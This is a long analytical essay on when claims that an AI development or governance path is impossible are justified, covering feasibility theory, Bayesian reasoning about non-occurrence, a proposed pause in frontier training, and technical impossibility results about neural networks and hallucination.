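# When Forecasts and Histories of AI Can Fairly Call a Path Impossible

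## The difference between impossible, infeasible, unlikely and unrealised

Forecasters and historians of artificial intelligence (AI) often say that some course of events cannot happen, or never could have happened. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to improve their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said no slowdown would happen, according to Business Today's *Machine vs. man* (2026).

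"Will not happen" is a weaker statement than "cannot happen", and the two need different evidence. Call a course of events in AI development or governance a path, once somebody has specified who does what and by when. To rule a path out is to assert that it has, or had, no real chance, as opposed to a low one. Four claims about a path sound much alike in ordinary speech:

- The path is impossible. A hard constraint blocks it, meaning a limit that no agent can overcome, such as a law of logic or physics.
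- The path is infeasible for the agents concerned. Those agents would have no reasonable prospect of bringing it about even if they tried. Other agents might, or the same agents ten years later.
- The path is unlikely. Its overall probability is low, for whatever reason, and a common reason is that nobody will try.
- The path is unrealised. It did not occur, and that is all.

Of these four terms, only "impossible" and "infeasible" rule anything out. Australia is virtually certain not to invade Tuvalu, a tiny Pacific island state, but Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, calls the invasion perfectly feasible because Australia would succeed if it tried. It is infeasible for one private citizen to settle the Israel–Palestine conflict single-handedly, even though no law of logic or nature prevents it. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, places feasibility between possibility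 and likelihood, so that it covers less than everything that could conceivably occur but more than what people will probably do.

"Infeasible" and "unlikely" can be distinguished by splitting a path's probability in two. Leaving accidents aside, the chance that a path occurs is the chance that the agents try, multiplied by the chance that they succeed if they try. Suppose a government has a 5% chance of attempting some policy and a 60% chance of success if it does. The path has only a 3% chance of occurring, though the policy is well within the government's power. A second government might be certain to try but have a 3% chance of success. A forecaster who reports only "3%" hides this difference, which matters to anyone hoping to change the outcome, because persuading the government to try would help only in the first country.

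Discussions of AI's future often confuse these claims. *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (Das, 2026) quotes the remark "You cannot stop these models from getting better". The speaker's reasons are business pressure and the possibility that China may go ahead if the United States stops. Those are reasons to doubt that companies will choose to stop, or that one country's stopping would be enough, but they don't show that stopping is impossible. The investor Gene Munster was equally absolute in Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026), saying "There's no way these companies are going to measurably back off". Munster cited the rivalry with China and the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting although both would be better off if both cooperated. That is an argument about what the companies will choose, so it supports "unlikely".

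### Kinds of possibility

Part of the trouble is that "cannot" has several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten sentences denying that something can be so or can be done, each true for a different reason. It also includes a dialogue in which Caesar says he could have left the palace because the doors were unlocked. Cleopatra agrees, but adds that he couldn't have, because he had promised to meet her. Neither is wrong, because "could" has a different sense in each claim. Four kinds of possibility matter most for AI paths.

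Another entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard definition that something is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. Very few proposals fail this test. Lawford-Smith's example of one that does is a theory that requires the state to give every citizen more than the average national income. A plan to keep every AI developer ahead of every other would also fail.

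Something is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of physics. *The Epistemology of Modality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a train travelling at 150 mph. Travelling faster than light is physically impossible.

A path is technically possible if people have, or will have by the stated date, the machines and methods it needs. Nobody can fly from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built an aircraft that fast, although the laws of physics allow one. Such an aircraft could be built later, so any technical limit needs a date. Lawford-Smith calls these limits time-sensitive hard constraints, and includes among them the absolute limits on a building project's budget and workforce, which block the project completely now but may not later.

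Institutional possibility concerns what laws, contracts, treaties and organisations permit or support. "You cannot deduct your holidays from your taxes" is true, but legislators could change the rule and a dishonest taxpayer could break it. Such obstacles are usually soft constraints, meaning that they lower the chance of success but people can alter them. Lawford-Smith names economic, institutional and cultural facts as the obvious examples, and points out that reformers can plan to weaken these obstacles gradually until they no longer constrain anyone.

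A speaker who moves from "the law forbids it" or "the market punishes it" to "it is impossible" treats a soft constraint as a hard one. This error is less common with physical limits, which do hold for everybody. It is easy to make with technical limits, because when the forecast is made, nobody can tell whether a missing method is impossible or just hasn't been found.

### Before and after the outcome

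Another sense of "cannot" causes particular trouble for historians. "Fred cannot be the killer" can mean that the known facts rule Fred out. A detective who knows fewer facts may correctly say that Fred might have done it. In this sense, a historian with a full record of some year can say that the leading developers cannot have halted their training then, because the record shows them training in every month. It does not follow from their having continued that they were unable to halt.

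Forecasters judge a path ex ante, before anyone knows the outcome, and historians judge it ex post, afterwards. Ex post, the probability that an unrealised path occurred is zero, but the chance it had at some earlier date need not be. Later evidence can properly change a historian's estimate of that earlier chance. For example, newly discovered company papers might show that a board had already drafted the order to halt, or had resolved never to give one. The outcome is also evidence, but people tend to give it too much weight, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias.

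### How much a non-occurrence proves

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the weight that the outcome deserves. Take a historian who is evenly divided between two hypotheses about a path: that it had no chance, and that it had a 10% chance. The path then fails to occur. If it had no chance, this result was certain. If it had a 10% chance, the result was still 90% probable. The revised probability of "no chance" is

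(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53.

The historian began at 50% and should end at about 53%. Nothing happened, which the historian expected under either hypothesis, so the outcome is only weak evidence for one over the other.

The result depends on the rival hypothesis. The table starts from even odds each time and gives the revised probability of "no chance".

| Chance per occasion under the rival hypothesis | After one non-occurrence | After ten independent non-occurrences |
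|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% | 52.5% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 74.1% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 90.9% | over 99.9% |

If a path isn't taken on one occasion, that is good evidence against the view that it was nearly certain, but weak evidence against the view that it had a one in ten chance. Someone who initially thought "no chance" and "one in ten" equally likely would need to see 28 independent non-occurrences to become 95% confident in "no chance". There are rarely that many comparable occasions in AI, and they are seldom independent. If five companies decline to halt for the same reason, that is closer to one observation than to five.

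When a policy was never realised, it matters a great deal whether anybody tried it. In the earlier example, the government had a 60% chance of success. Suppose it is equally likely that the policy was infeasible and would certainly have failed. If the government tried and failed, the probability of "infeasible" rises from 50% to about 71%. If it never tried, the probability stays at 50%, because the two hypotheses differ only over what would have followed an attempt. But officials sometimes leave a policy alone because they have good private grounds for thinking it hopeless, and then their inaction is some evidence that it was infeasible. A historian who relies on this evidence should show that the officials had such grounds.

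By contrast, a single occurrence is enough to refute "impossible". If an event has no chance of happening, the probability of observing it is zero, so observing it once reduces the probability of the "no chance" hypothesis to zero, whether it was 50% or 99% before.

However, a path's occurrence refutes the claim that it is impossible only for the version that occurred and for any weaker versions that this one contains. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training", as The Business Times reported. If every leading company slowed down as he asked, that would refute the claim that a slowdown is impossible, but not the claim that those companies cannot pause. A pause is a deliberate halt to frontier training, which is the training of models at or beyond the capability of the strongest existing ones. Likewise, a two-week pause by one company would not settle whether all of them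 could pause for a year. A year-long pause by every developer, however, would show that any one of them could pause for a month, because the longer pause includes the shorter one. Loose wording makes this rule hard to apply, and the analyst Ed Zitron complained to a reporter, in an article on MyJoyOnline, that nobody had given a substantive explanation of what "slowdown" means.

Philosophers disagree about whether the fact that something happened also refutes the claim that it was infeasible. Juha Räikkä thought it trivial that whatever happened must have been feasible. Campaigners often reason the same way when they argue that, because slavery was abolished after people had thought abolition hopeless, causes that seem hopeless today may also be feasible. Southwood and Wiens reject this inference in *“Actual” Does Not Imply “Feasible”* because some things happen by fluke. They cite David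 Estlund's example of drawing the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack. Somebody who draws it has shown that it was possible, but not that they had the ability to do it. Southwood and Wiens do not say that abolition was infeasible, only that its happening does not prove it was feasible. Their argument seems right for forecasting. An AI treaty that passed because of one freak vote would prove that such treaties are possible, but it would be little evidence of the next negotiators' prospects.

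### Who relies on these claims, and what mistakes cost

Investors act on such judgements within hours. Asianet Newsable reported that several large AI stocks fell by 4% to 8% after Amodei's essay. Munster, who thought a real slowdown out of the question, called the reaction excessive and kept his favourable view of the shares. Governments act on such judgements more slowly and with more at stake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), addresses its advice on using forecasts mainly to American executive agencies, Congress and the national security community. It treats the forecast and the set of feasible actions as separate inputs to a decision, alongside the decision-maker's values, constraints and tolerance for risk.

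That separation explains why a false exclusion does so much damage. An official told that a policy has a 10% chance of working can weigh that chance against the benefit, but one told that it is infeasible stops considering it. As Southwood observes, people treat feasibility as a condition for considering an option, so mistaken ideas about it lead them to settle for less than they should, excuse the status quo and close debate too early. The opposite mistake, a false inclusion, leads people to spend money, time and political credit on a hopeless path. It can also do worse than waste effort, as in Southwood's example of the failed Marxist experiments of the twentieth century, whose planners had lost touch with credible assumptions about institutions and human motives.

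Which mistake is worse depends on the stakes. Suppose that success on some path would be worth 100 units, that continuing to study it takes resources worth 3, and that dropping it forfeits any chance of success. A planner evenly divided between "no chance" and "10% chance" should put the overall chance at 5%, which gives an expected benefit of 5 units and justifies the study. After one non-occurrence the overall chance is 4.7%, and the path is still worth keeping. The chance drops below 3% only after the ninth independent non-occurrence. Even then, the planner should give a probability of 28% to the hypothesis that the path has a real chance each time, so the planner should drop it because the expected benefit no longer justifies the resources, not because success is impossible.

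Describing harmful paths requires the same care. Huang told an interviewer that there was a "0 per cent chance" of the world ending in 2030, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end* (2026). If the chance were literally zero, there would be no reason to prepare. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for grave harms even when they seem unlikely, as defence planners do when they prepare thoroughly for a conflict over Taiwan even if they think it improbable.

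Lawford-Smith argues that the bar for calling an outcome "infeasible" should be high, because nobody should rule out a very good outcome without being fairly sure that it is out of reach. But a high bar excludes almost nothing, and a planner still has to choose among the remaining options. She therefore recommends mostly ranking options by how feasible they are, and keeping the yes-or-no verdict for the few that a hard constraint blocks.

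Anyone making or judging a claim of this kind does best to start by establishing who could do what, by when, and with which facts held fixed. If the path is technical, the next step is to look for a hard constraint; if it is a matter of governance, the next step is to ask what the agents could achieve and whether they would try. The claim then needs a date, since a path can be open one year and closed the next. Judging a path that nobody took requires a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if some past fact had been different. The steps after that are to check for bias and to choose a probability, worded plainly enough for someone else to score later.

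## Stating the claim: who could do what, by when, with which facts held fixed

The remark that Das reported, "You cannot stop these models from getting better", leaves unclear who "you" is. It might mean one company, the United States government or everybody alive, and the claim could be true of one and false of another. The remark also has no date, and "stop" could mean a week's halt or a permanent end. Nobody can test the claim in that form, so the first step is to specify the actor, the date and what counts as stopping.

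Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, treat feasibility as a relation between agents, actions, outcomes and contexts. Their schema has four blanks:

It is feasible for X to φ to bring about O in Z.

X is the agent, φ (the Greek letter phi) is the action, O is the outcome and Z is the set of circumstances. A forecaster also needs a date, which Lawford-Smith supplies by asking whether the agent has a suitable action available within a stated period.

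People most often leave out the agent, the "who" of the claim. In one of Lawford-Smith's examples, somebody must pick all the grapes in a vineyard before they rot. A fruit-pickers' union can do it, but a single picker can't. A crowd of strangers with no way of making decisions together isn't an agent, so "the crowd could do it" has no clear meaning. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, warn that "we" can refer to more or fewer people as a sentence goes on. In "We could stop AI if we wanted to, but we can't make China agree", "we" means humanity in the first half and the United States in the second, so the two halves neither contradict nor answer each other.

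"Feasible for" also differs from "feasible that". Suppose Stephanie could force Jonathan to run ten kilometres by threatening to put dairy products in his vegan meals. Then it is feasible that Jonathan runs, because Stephanie can make him, whether or not he would manage it unprompted. Similarly, if a regulator could order a company to halt its training, it may be feasible that the company halts, even if its managers could never get their investors to accept a halt.

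The outcome needs as much care, because speakers often leave part of it out. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* (Wiens 2012) discusses Prodipto Ghosh, a former Indian civil servant, who said it was not feasible for India to do more about climate change at that stage, because doing more would constrain its growth. So Ghosh ruled out a joint outcome, more action on climate with undiminished growth. Similarly, "America cannot stop" is often short for "America cannot stop and keep its lead over China", which is a claim about a different outcome O.

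### Two tests

Once a claim is fully specified, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith apply two tests, which Hamlin (2017) quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways*. Under the binary test, a path is feasible only if no hard constraint rules out agent X bringing about outcome O by the specified action. The scalar test ranks paths. One outcome is more feasible for X than another is for Y if X would be more likely to succeed by trying than Y would, given the soft constraints.

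Lawford-Smith writes both as probabilities. An outcome passes the binary test if at least one available action A gives it any chance at all:

P(O | A) > 0

Its degree of feasibility is its probability given the best action available:

P(O | best A)

The word "best" matters because the chance of success depends on what the actor tries. Lawford-Smith compares the chance that a window breaks if she throws a brick at it with the chance that it breaks if she stares at it. Likewise, someone who wants to show that a government cannot bring about a halt in training has to consider the government's most effective measure. The failure of a voluntary pledge wouldn't show this, because a pledge, like staring at the window, is a weak attempt.

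The binary test is very permissive. Brennan and Southwood imagine a person with no medical knowledge attempting brain surgery. No law of logic or nature prevents this person from making exactly the right movements by luck, but nobody would call the operation feasible. Plain probability does no better as a definition. Their second case is a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed instead of going to his daughter's hockey game. Going is still feasible for him. The two cases differ in what would happen if each person tried. Brennan and Southwood therefore define feasibility as a reasonable probability of success conditional on trying, which philosophers call the conditional probability account.

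They don't say how high a probability must be to count as reasonable. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, assumes 50% to simplify her discussion but is open to a higher or lower figure. A forecaster can avoid the question by stating the probability.

### The arithmetic of trying

Multiplying the chance of trying by the chance of success leaves out outcomes that come about without any attempt. With T for the agent's trying, the full formula is

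P(O) = P(T) × P(O | T) + P(not T) × P(O | not T)

If a government has a 5% chance of trying some policy and a 40% chance of success if it tries, and the outcome never happens otherwise, the forecast is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, or 2%. Separating the two factors also shows which efforts would raise the forecast most. A campaign that raised the chance of trying from 5% to 50% would raise the forecast to 20%, while a research programme that doubled the chance of success to 80% would raise it only to 4% if the chance of trying stayed at 5%.

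A government's chance of success when it chooses to try can differ from its chance if persuaded to try, because governments don't try things at random moments. Suppose this government will try only after a serious accident, which has a 5% chance of happening and would also make the public more cooperative. An attempt would succeed 40% of the time after an accident, but only 10% of the time without one. The forecast is still 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%. But if reformers persuaded the government to try whether or not there was an accident, its chance of success would be 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.115, or about 12%. Advice to reformers should use this counterfactual figure, because the 40% covers only the occasions on which the government would try of its own accord. Lawford-Smith accepts in a note that conditional probabilities may run into problems and that a counterfactual may have to replace them.

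"Trying" also has to mean making a sustained attempt, which Stemplowska requires so that an agent doesn't fail just by giving up early. A company that announces a six-month halt and drops it after a week has not tried, and its failure is weak evidence that it could not have halted for six months. But a believer in the policy can then explain away every failure as a lack of real effort. Stemplowska sees the same difficulty in judging individuals, since an observer can always insist that someone who had really tried would have succeeded. The remedy is to specify in advance what will count as an attempt, such as a signed order, a named official in charge and three months of enforcement.

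### "Will not" and "cannot"

The conditional probability account leaves the agent's own reluctance out of the calculation. Whether it should is the main dispute about it.

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, gives the best-known defence of leaving motivation out of the facts held fixed. He asks whether selfishness could excuse people from the demands of justice, and proposes that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up. For example, if Joe cares so little about his neighbour that he is certain never to help, he can still help, because he would succeed if he tried. The fact that he won't help does not support the claim that he can't. Estlund also argues that even someone who cannot bring herself to do something may still be able to do it. He imagines men who cannot stand to be at a business meeting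 with a woman. Others may have to plan around this, but it does not release the men from their duty not to discriminate.

Wiens objects that people don't use "feasible" this way. When an economist says that closing tax loopholes is more politically feasible than raising taxes on millionaires, she is very probably counting a lack of political will as an obstacle. An analysis that assumes everybody tries leaves out whatever stops them from trying. Wiens instead models feasibility on a budget. A shopper with $100 can buy three items at $5, four at $10 and three at $15, but not five of each, which would cost $150. Wiens extends the budget to cover technology, institutions and motivation as well as money. A path is infeasible if people, starting from what they have, couldn't get enough of these resources to bring it about.

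Wiens counts motivation as part of the budget, but this doesn't mean that AI companies "cannot" stop just because they don't want to. His account lets people convert one resource into another, so they can use laws and technology to create incentives that produce the missing motivation. On this view, present unwillingness makes a path infeasible only if no available series of steps would overcome it. Wiens and Estlund disagree about whether motivation belongs in the budget, but neither would let a forecaster infer "nobody can" from "nobody wants to" alone.

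*The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) defends the two tests but gives up one argument for them. Lawford-Smith had set the agent's motivation aside partly because she didn't want "to let agents off the moral hook". Wiens and Silva reply that a definition of feasibility shouldn't depend on whom we would like to blame. Silva still sets motivation aside, but does so by adopting an analysis of ability on which people are able to do whatever they would do if they tried. Silva allows that a person paralysed by fear during an armed robbery may be unable even to try, but thinks such states are too rare to matter much in politics.

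In later work, Wiens argues that the line between hard and soft constraints is a false one because economic and institutional resources have hard limits too. Silva replies that some financial limits are hard and others are soft, and a theory can recognise both. That seems right, but the forecaster still has to sort them. When a company's managers say it cannot afford a six-month halt, they may mean that it would run out of cash in the fourth month, in which case an attempt would fail, or that it would earn less. On Lawford-Smith's account, lower earnings leave the halt just as feasible but make the company less likely to try it. Wiens would say the strain on its resources makes the halt less feasible.

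Stemplowska separates unwillingness from inability by asking whether any conceivable incentive would get the agent to act. If one would, the agent is merely unwilling. A company that would halt for a large enough payment is unwilling, however firmly it refuses today. The test sets a low bar for ability, since Stemplowska counts even incentives that nobody could really offer, such as immortality. It can show that "cannot" is the wrong word, but it gives little idea of how likely the company is to halt.

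For forecasting, I would settle the dispute by reporting both factors. Obstacles to trying lower P(T), and obstacles to succeeding lower P(O | T), so a forecaster who publishes both probabilities shows people everything Wiens wants them to see. Estlund grants that an institutional proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave.

### Agents with many members

Publishing two numbers doesn't remove every difficulty, because the same unwillingness can fall under either factor depending on who X is. Silva's example is American healthcare. A small group of volunteers with day jobs has little prospect of reforming it, and the hostility of Congress is one of the soft constraints they face. The president and the members of Congress together could reform it with little more than their votes. Their hostility is then the agent's own motivation, so it lowers the chance of trying rather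 than the feasibility estimate. Lawford-Smith makes a similar comparison with emigration from North Korea. Kim Jong-un could easily lift the restrictions on leaving, but Australia can hardly take in North Korean immigrants while he keeps those restrictions in place.

The larger the group, the easier it is to make something look feasible by treating the group as one agent. Stemplowska asks whether everybody on the planet who is physically able could touch their own nose next Tuesday. If they all tried, they would probably succeed, so the conditional probability account rates the feat as highly feasible, more so than scoring a planned goal in football. Stemplowska finds that absurd, because billions of people have no way of deciding on the plan or even hearing about it in time. Her own account therefore requires that the people involved be in a position to know how to perform the action, or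 at least to know that their part in it is needed. Her second example has two people in separate rooms who can't communicate. Each faces 1,000 numbered buttons, and they will save a life only if they press the same number. Pressing a button is easy, but if they choose at random, their chance of matching is one in a thousand.

"Humanity could simply stop building AI" has the same defect as the claim about noses. "The leading developers could stop" may have it too, depending on how they can decide together. Suppose there are five, and one of them calls for a joint halt. If each of the other four has an independent 50% chance of joining, the chance that all four join is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If instead the five have set up a council with the power to bind them all, and the council is X, the estimate no longer has to account for whether each member would choose to halt. The chance that a halt would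 hold once the council ordered it might be 80%. Both numbers could be correct at once because they are for different actors. In practice each developer would probably watch what the others did, so their choices wouldn't be independent, and the 6% could be much too low or too high. A forecaster who makes "the developers" the subject of a claim should say how they would reach a decision.

### Which facts stay fixed

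The last blank, Z, affects the verdict most. Some philosophers have concluded that "feasible" has no single correct meaning, and that the right response to "Is it feasible?" is to ask which facts are held fixed. In a hypothetical country, parliament might pass a law by the end of 2028 halting all frontier training on its territory. The country has inspectors who could enforce the law. A trade agreement forbids such a law, but the country can leave the agreement on six months' notice. Most members of parliament oppose the law. Each row of the table adds to the facts held fixed in the rows above it.

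| Facts held fixed | Can the parliament do it? |
|---|---|
| The laws of logic and physics | Yes |
| The technology and inspectors now available | Yes |
| Existing laws and agreements | No |
| The members' present preferences | No |
| The votes the members will in fact cast | No, and the same goes for every other law they will not pass |

Every row describes the same country. Two commentators could agree on every fact about it and still contradict each other, because one is thinking of the second row and the other of the fourth.

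The last row makes "impossible" mean "did not happen", which is useless. The fourth row is nearly as bad and much more common. If the people who could adopt a policy have so far preferred not to, an analyst who holds both their preferences and their circumstances fixed must conclude that they never will. By that standard almost every untried policy is impossible, and the analyst can say so without studying any of them. Silva reports that 12.6% of Americans supported same-sex marriage in 1988 and 54.9% in 2014, the year before it became legal nationwide. An analyst in 1988 who held opinion fixed would have called nationwide legalization impossible at any date. Fixed preferences don't always rule a policy out, because people with the same preferences choose differently when prices, threats or information change. A government that has always disliked regulation may still regulate after a disaster.

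A forecaster can also hold fixed what people know. Hamlin calls space flight in the early twentieth century absolutely feasible, but infeasible relative to what people then knew. A forecaster who says no method exists for verifying an AI treaty is also making a claim relative to present knowledge, and the claim will need revising if somebody invents such a method.

Which facts to hold fixed depends on the purpose of the claim. A small party deciding whether to spend this session looking for votes should take the other parties' views largely as they are. If the same party is planning a ten-year campaign to change those views, holding them fixed would assume that the campaign will fail. A sensible rule is to hold fixed whatever the person relying on the claim could not change in the time available, and to list those facts alongside the verdict. The list should never include what the proposal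 is meant to change. For example, "a halt is impossible because the law allows training" is not a valid objection to a bill that would change that law.

### One sentence, five claims

The five claims below are versions of "AI development cannot be stopped" that people could check, though many other versions are possible. Each claim names an agent, an action, an outcome, a date and the facts held fixed. "Cannot" means infeasible for that agent, even with a sustained attempt. The claims need different evidence, and a reader can accept some and reject others without contradiction.

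1. Anthropic's board and managers cannot, by ordering their own staff to stop, keep the company out of frontier training for the first six months of 2027, given its existing contracts and its rivals' present plans.
2. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI cannot, by an agreement among themselves, all suspend frontier training for the whole of 2028, given American competition law as it stands and the present plans of Chinese developers.
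3. The president and Congress of the United States cannot, by passing and enforcing a statute, end frontier training in American data centres by the end of 2028, given the Constitution and the inspectors and tools that federal agencies now have.
4. The governments of the United States and China cannot, by a treaty with mutual inspection, end frontier training throughout the world by the end of 2030, given the inspection methods that exist in December 2026 and the present policies of other countries.
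5. No government, company or alliance can, by any means, prevent every further improvement in AI software anywhere in the world between 2027 and 2040, given the laws of physics and the chips and published methods already in circulation.

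## Ruling out a technical path

A claim about what a technology can do needs the same details as a claim about what a government can do. "Neural networks cannot reason" doesn't specify which networks, what counts as reasoning or by what date. With those details, a claim of impossibility can rest on one of three grounds. The strongest is a theorem proving that no method of a certain kind can do the task. A physical or resource limit, such as a shortage of electricity, is weaker because such limits often change. The weakest is a record of failure, where people have tried and not succeeded, or progress seems to have stalled.

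An impossibility theorem rules out a path for a real system only where that system matches the theorem's mathematical model. Where it does, no amount of ingenuity or spending can get around the result. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists dozens of such results. It notes that the one for "uninterruptibility" holds only under limited assumptions, and its entry for the unpredictability of superhuman AI includes a question about how to define "superhuman".

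### What Minsky and Papert proved

The best-known impossibility result about neural networks is in *Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. A perceptron is a simple pattern-recognising machine. Each of its detectors outputs 1 or 0 depending on some of the points in an image. The machine multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights but not the detectors.

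The smallest case has two points, one detector for each, and the question whether exactly one point is black. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, a correct machine must satisfy four conditions:

- Neither point is black, so the answer is no: 0 ≤ θ
- Only the first is black, so the answer is yes: w₁ > θ
- Only the second is black, so the answer is yes: w₂ > θ
- Both are black, so the answer is no: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

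Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. A perceptron can determine whether the number of black points in an image is odd only if at least one of its detectors covers every point. For any fixed limit on the number of points per detector, there are image sizes at which a perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece.

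These conclusions depend on the machine having a single layer of adjustable weights on top of limited detectors. With an extra layer, the two-point problem is easy. One intermediate unit detects whether at least one point is black, another detects whether both are, and the output unit answers "yes" if the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could compute such things, but they doubted that the perceptron's attractive features, including its guarantee of learning, would carry over. They called this "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and asked other researchers to confirm or reject it.

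The theorems in *Perceptrons* (1969) still hold, but the book's judgement that extending them to multilayer networks would be fruitless was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works out how much each weight in each layer contributed to an error, and developers still use it to train large networks. The judgement was only a conjecture, so anyone who cited the book in 1970 as proof that neural networks were a dead end was mistaken.

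*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar result for trigram models, the dominant language models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. One example sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" and should end "her mind". Another begins with "He" instead and should end "his mind". A trigram model makes the same prediction for both because the last two words are "out of" in each case, so it must be wrong at least half the time across the two. Using more of the preceding words would help, but the data needed grow exponentially with the number of words. Developers of modern language models avoided this limit by using a different kind of model.

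### Is human-like AI too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much broader claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They set out to prove that creating human-like or human-level AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow so fast with the problem's complexity that nobody could supply them. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

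Their proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. The engineer can draw as many samples as needed from a distribution D, where each sample pairs a situation s with a behaviour that a human might show in it. The data contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

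Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set that a human might show in situation s, and n measures how long the description of a situation can be. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, a program choosing at random succeeds 5% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia has to beat that rate by only a small margin, ε(n). The margin may shrink as n grows, though no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The method also doesn't have to work every time.

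The argument then uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already know to be intractable. The solver receives sample inputs labelled yes or no and must determine whether a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver is promised that one of the two is true. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, the solver could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. A program that beat chance would show that the labels were predictable, and if repeated runs produced no such program, the solver could conclude that they weren't. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. On the standard but unproved assumption that problems this hard have no efficient solution, such a method cannot exist.

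In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) replies that D changes meaning. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability.) Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, because Perfect-vs-Chance allows any of them. The proof therefore rules out a method that learns every such distribution, but not one that learns human behaviour and fails on, say, the output of a cryptographic function. Computer scientists had known for decades that some easily computed functions are not learnable.

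Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. No step of the mathematics changes, so the proof would also make learning to label ImageNet intractable, yet researchers trained a network to do it in 2012. A similar substitution would imply that no machine can learn to separate dark images from light ones.

Knowing something about a rule can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to learn it. There are 1,024 possible strings of ten binary digits. If any rule could assign them yes-or-no labels, a learner who has seen 1,023 labels still knows nothing about the last. If the learner knows that the rule is one of 1,000 candidates, ten well-chosen examples may be enough, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Machine learning researchers call a method's built-in preference for some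 rules over others its inductive bias. Guerzhoy points out that image-recognition networks learned well partly because their inductive bias suited natural images, and that an impossibility proof about human behaviour would probably have to show that no suitable bias exists.

van Rooij and colleagues defend the move from the model to the world by saying that real engineers have it harder than Dr. Ingenia, so the proof gives a lower bound on the real difficulty. That would follow if every idealisation made the task easier. The perfect data do make it easier, but the demand that the method cope with every distribution may make it far harder, and then the result is no lower bound.

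Guerzhoy also considers whether the proof could be repaired by noting that people with pen and paper can carry out algorithms, perhaps including unlearnable ones, so human behaviour might contain the hard cases. He answers that it is far from obvious that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their minds. If the data include the written steps, the learning problem may become easier. If the steps are left out, the problem may become artificial, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. His objection defeats the proof as it stands but, as he acknowledges, does not prove that human behaviour is learnable.

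### Two meanings of "inevitable"

Researchers say that a language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible falsehood. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines the term within a "formal world", where a function f gives the one correct answer to every possible question. A model hallucinates if even one of its answers differs from f's.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We can number all the models, including each model at every stage of its training, and number all the questions. We then choose f so that its answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, its answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong, and a slight change to the construction makes each model wrong on infinitely many. Neither more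 data nor a better design would help, because f is built to contradict whatever the models answer.

The conclusion depends on letting the truth be any computable function, including one chosen to defeat the models. Nobody has shown that the facts people ask about have this adversarial form. Xu and colleagues reply that the formal world is part of the real world, and they list natural problems that are too hard for existing models. One is to list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ strings, so we can safely rule out a model listing them all, but we can rule out people and ordinary computers doing it too.

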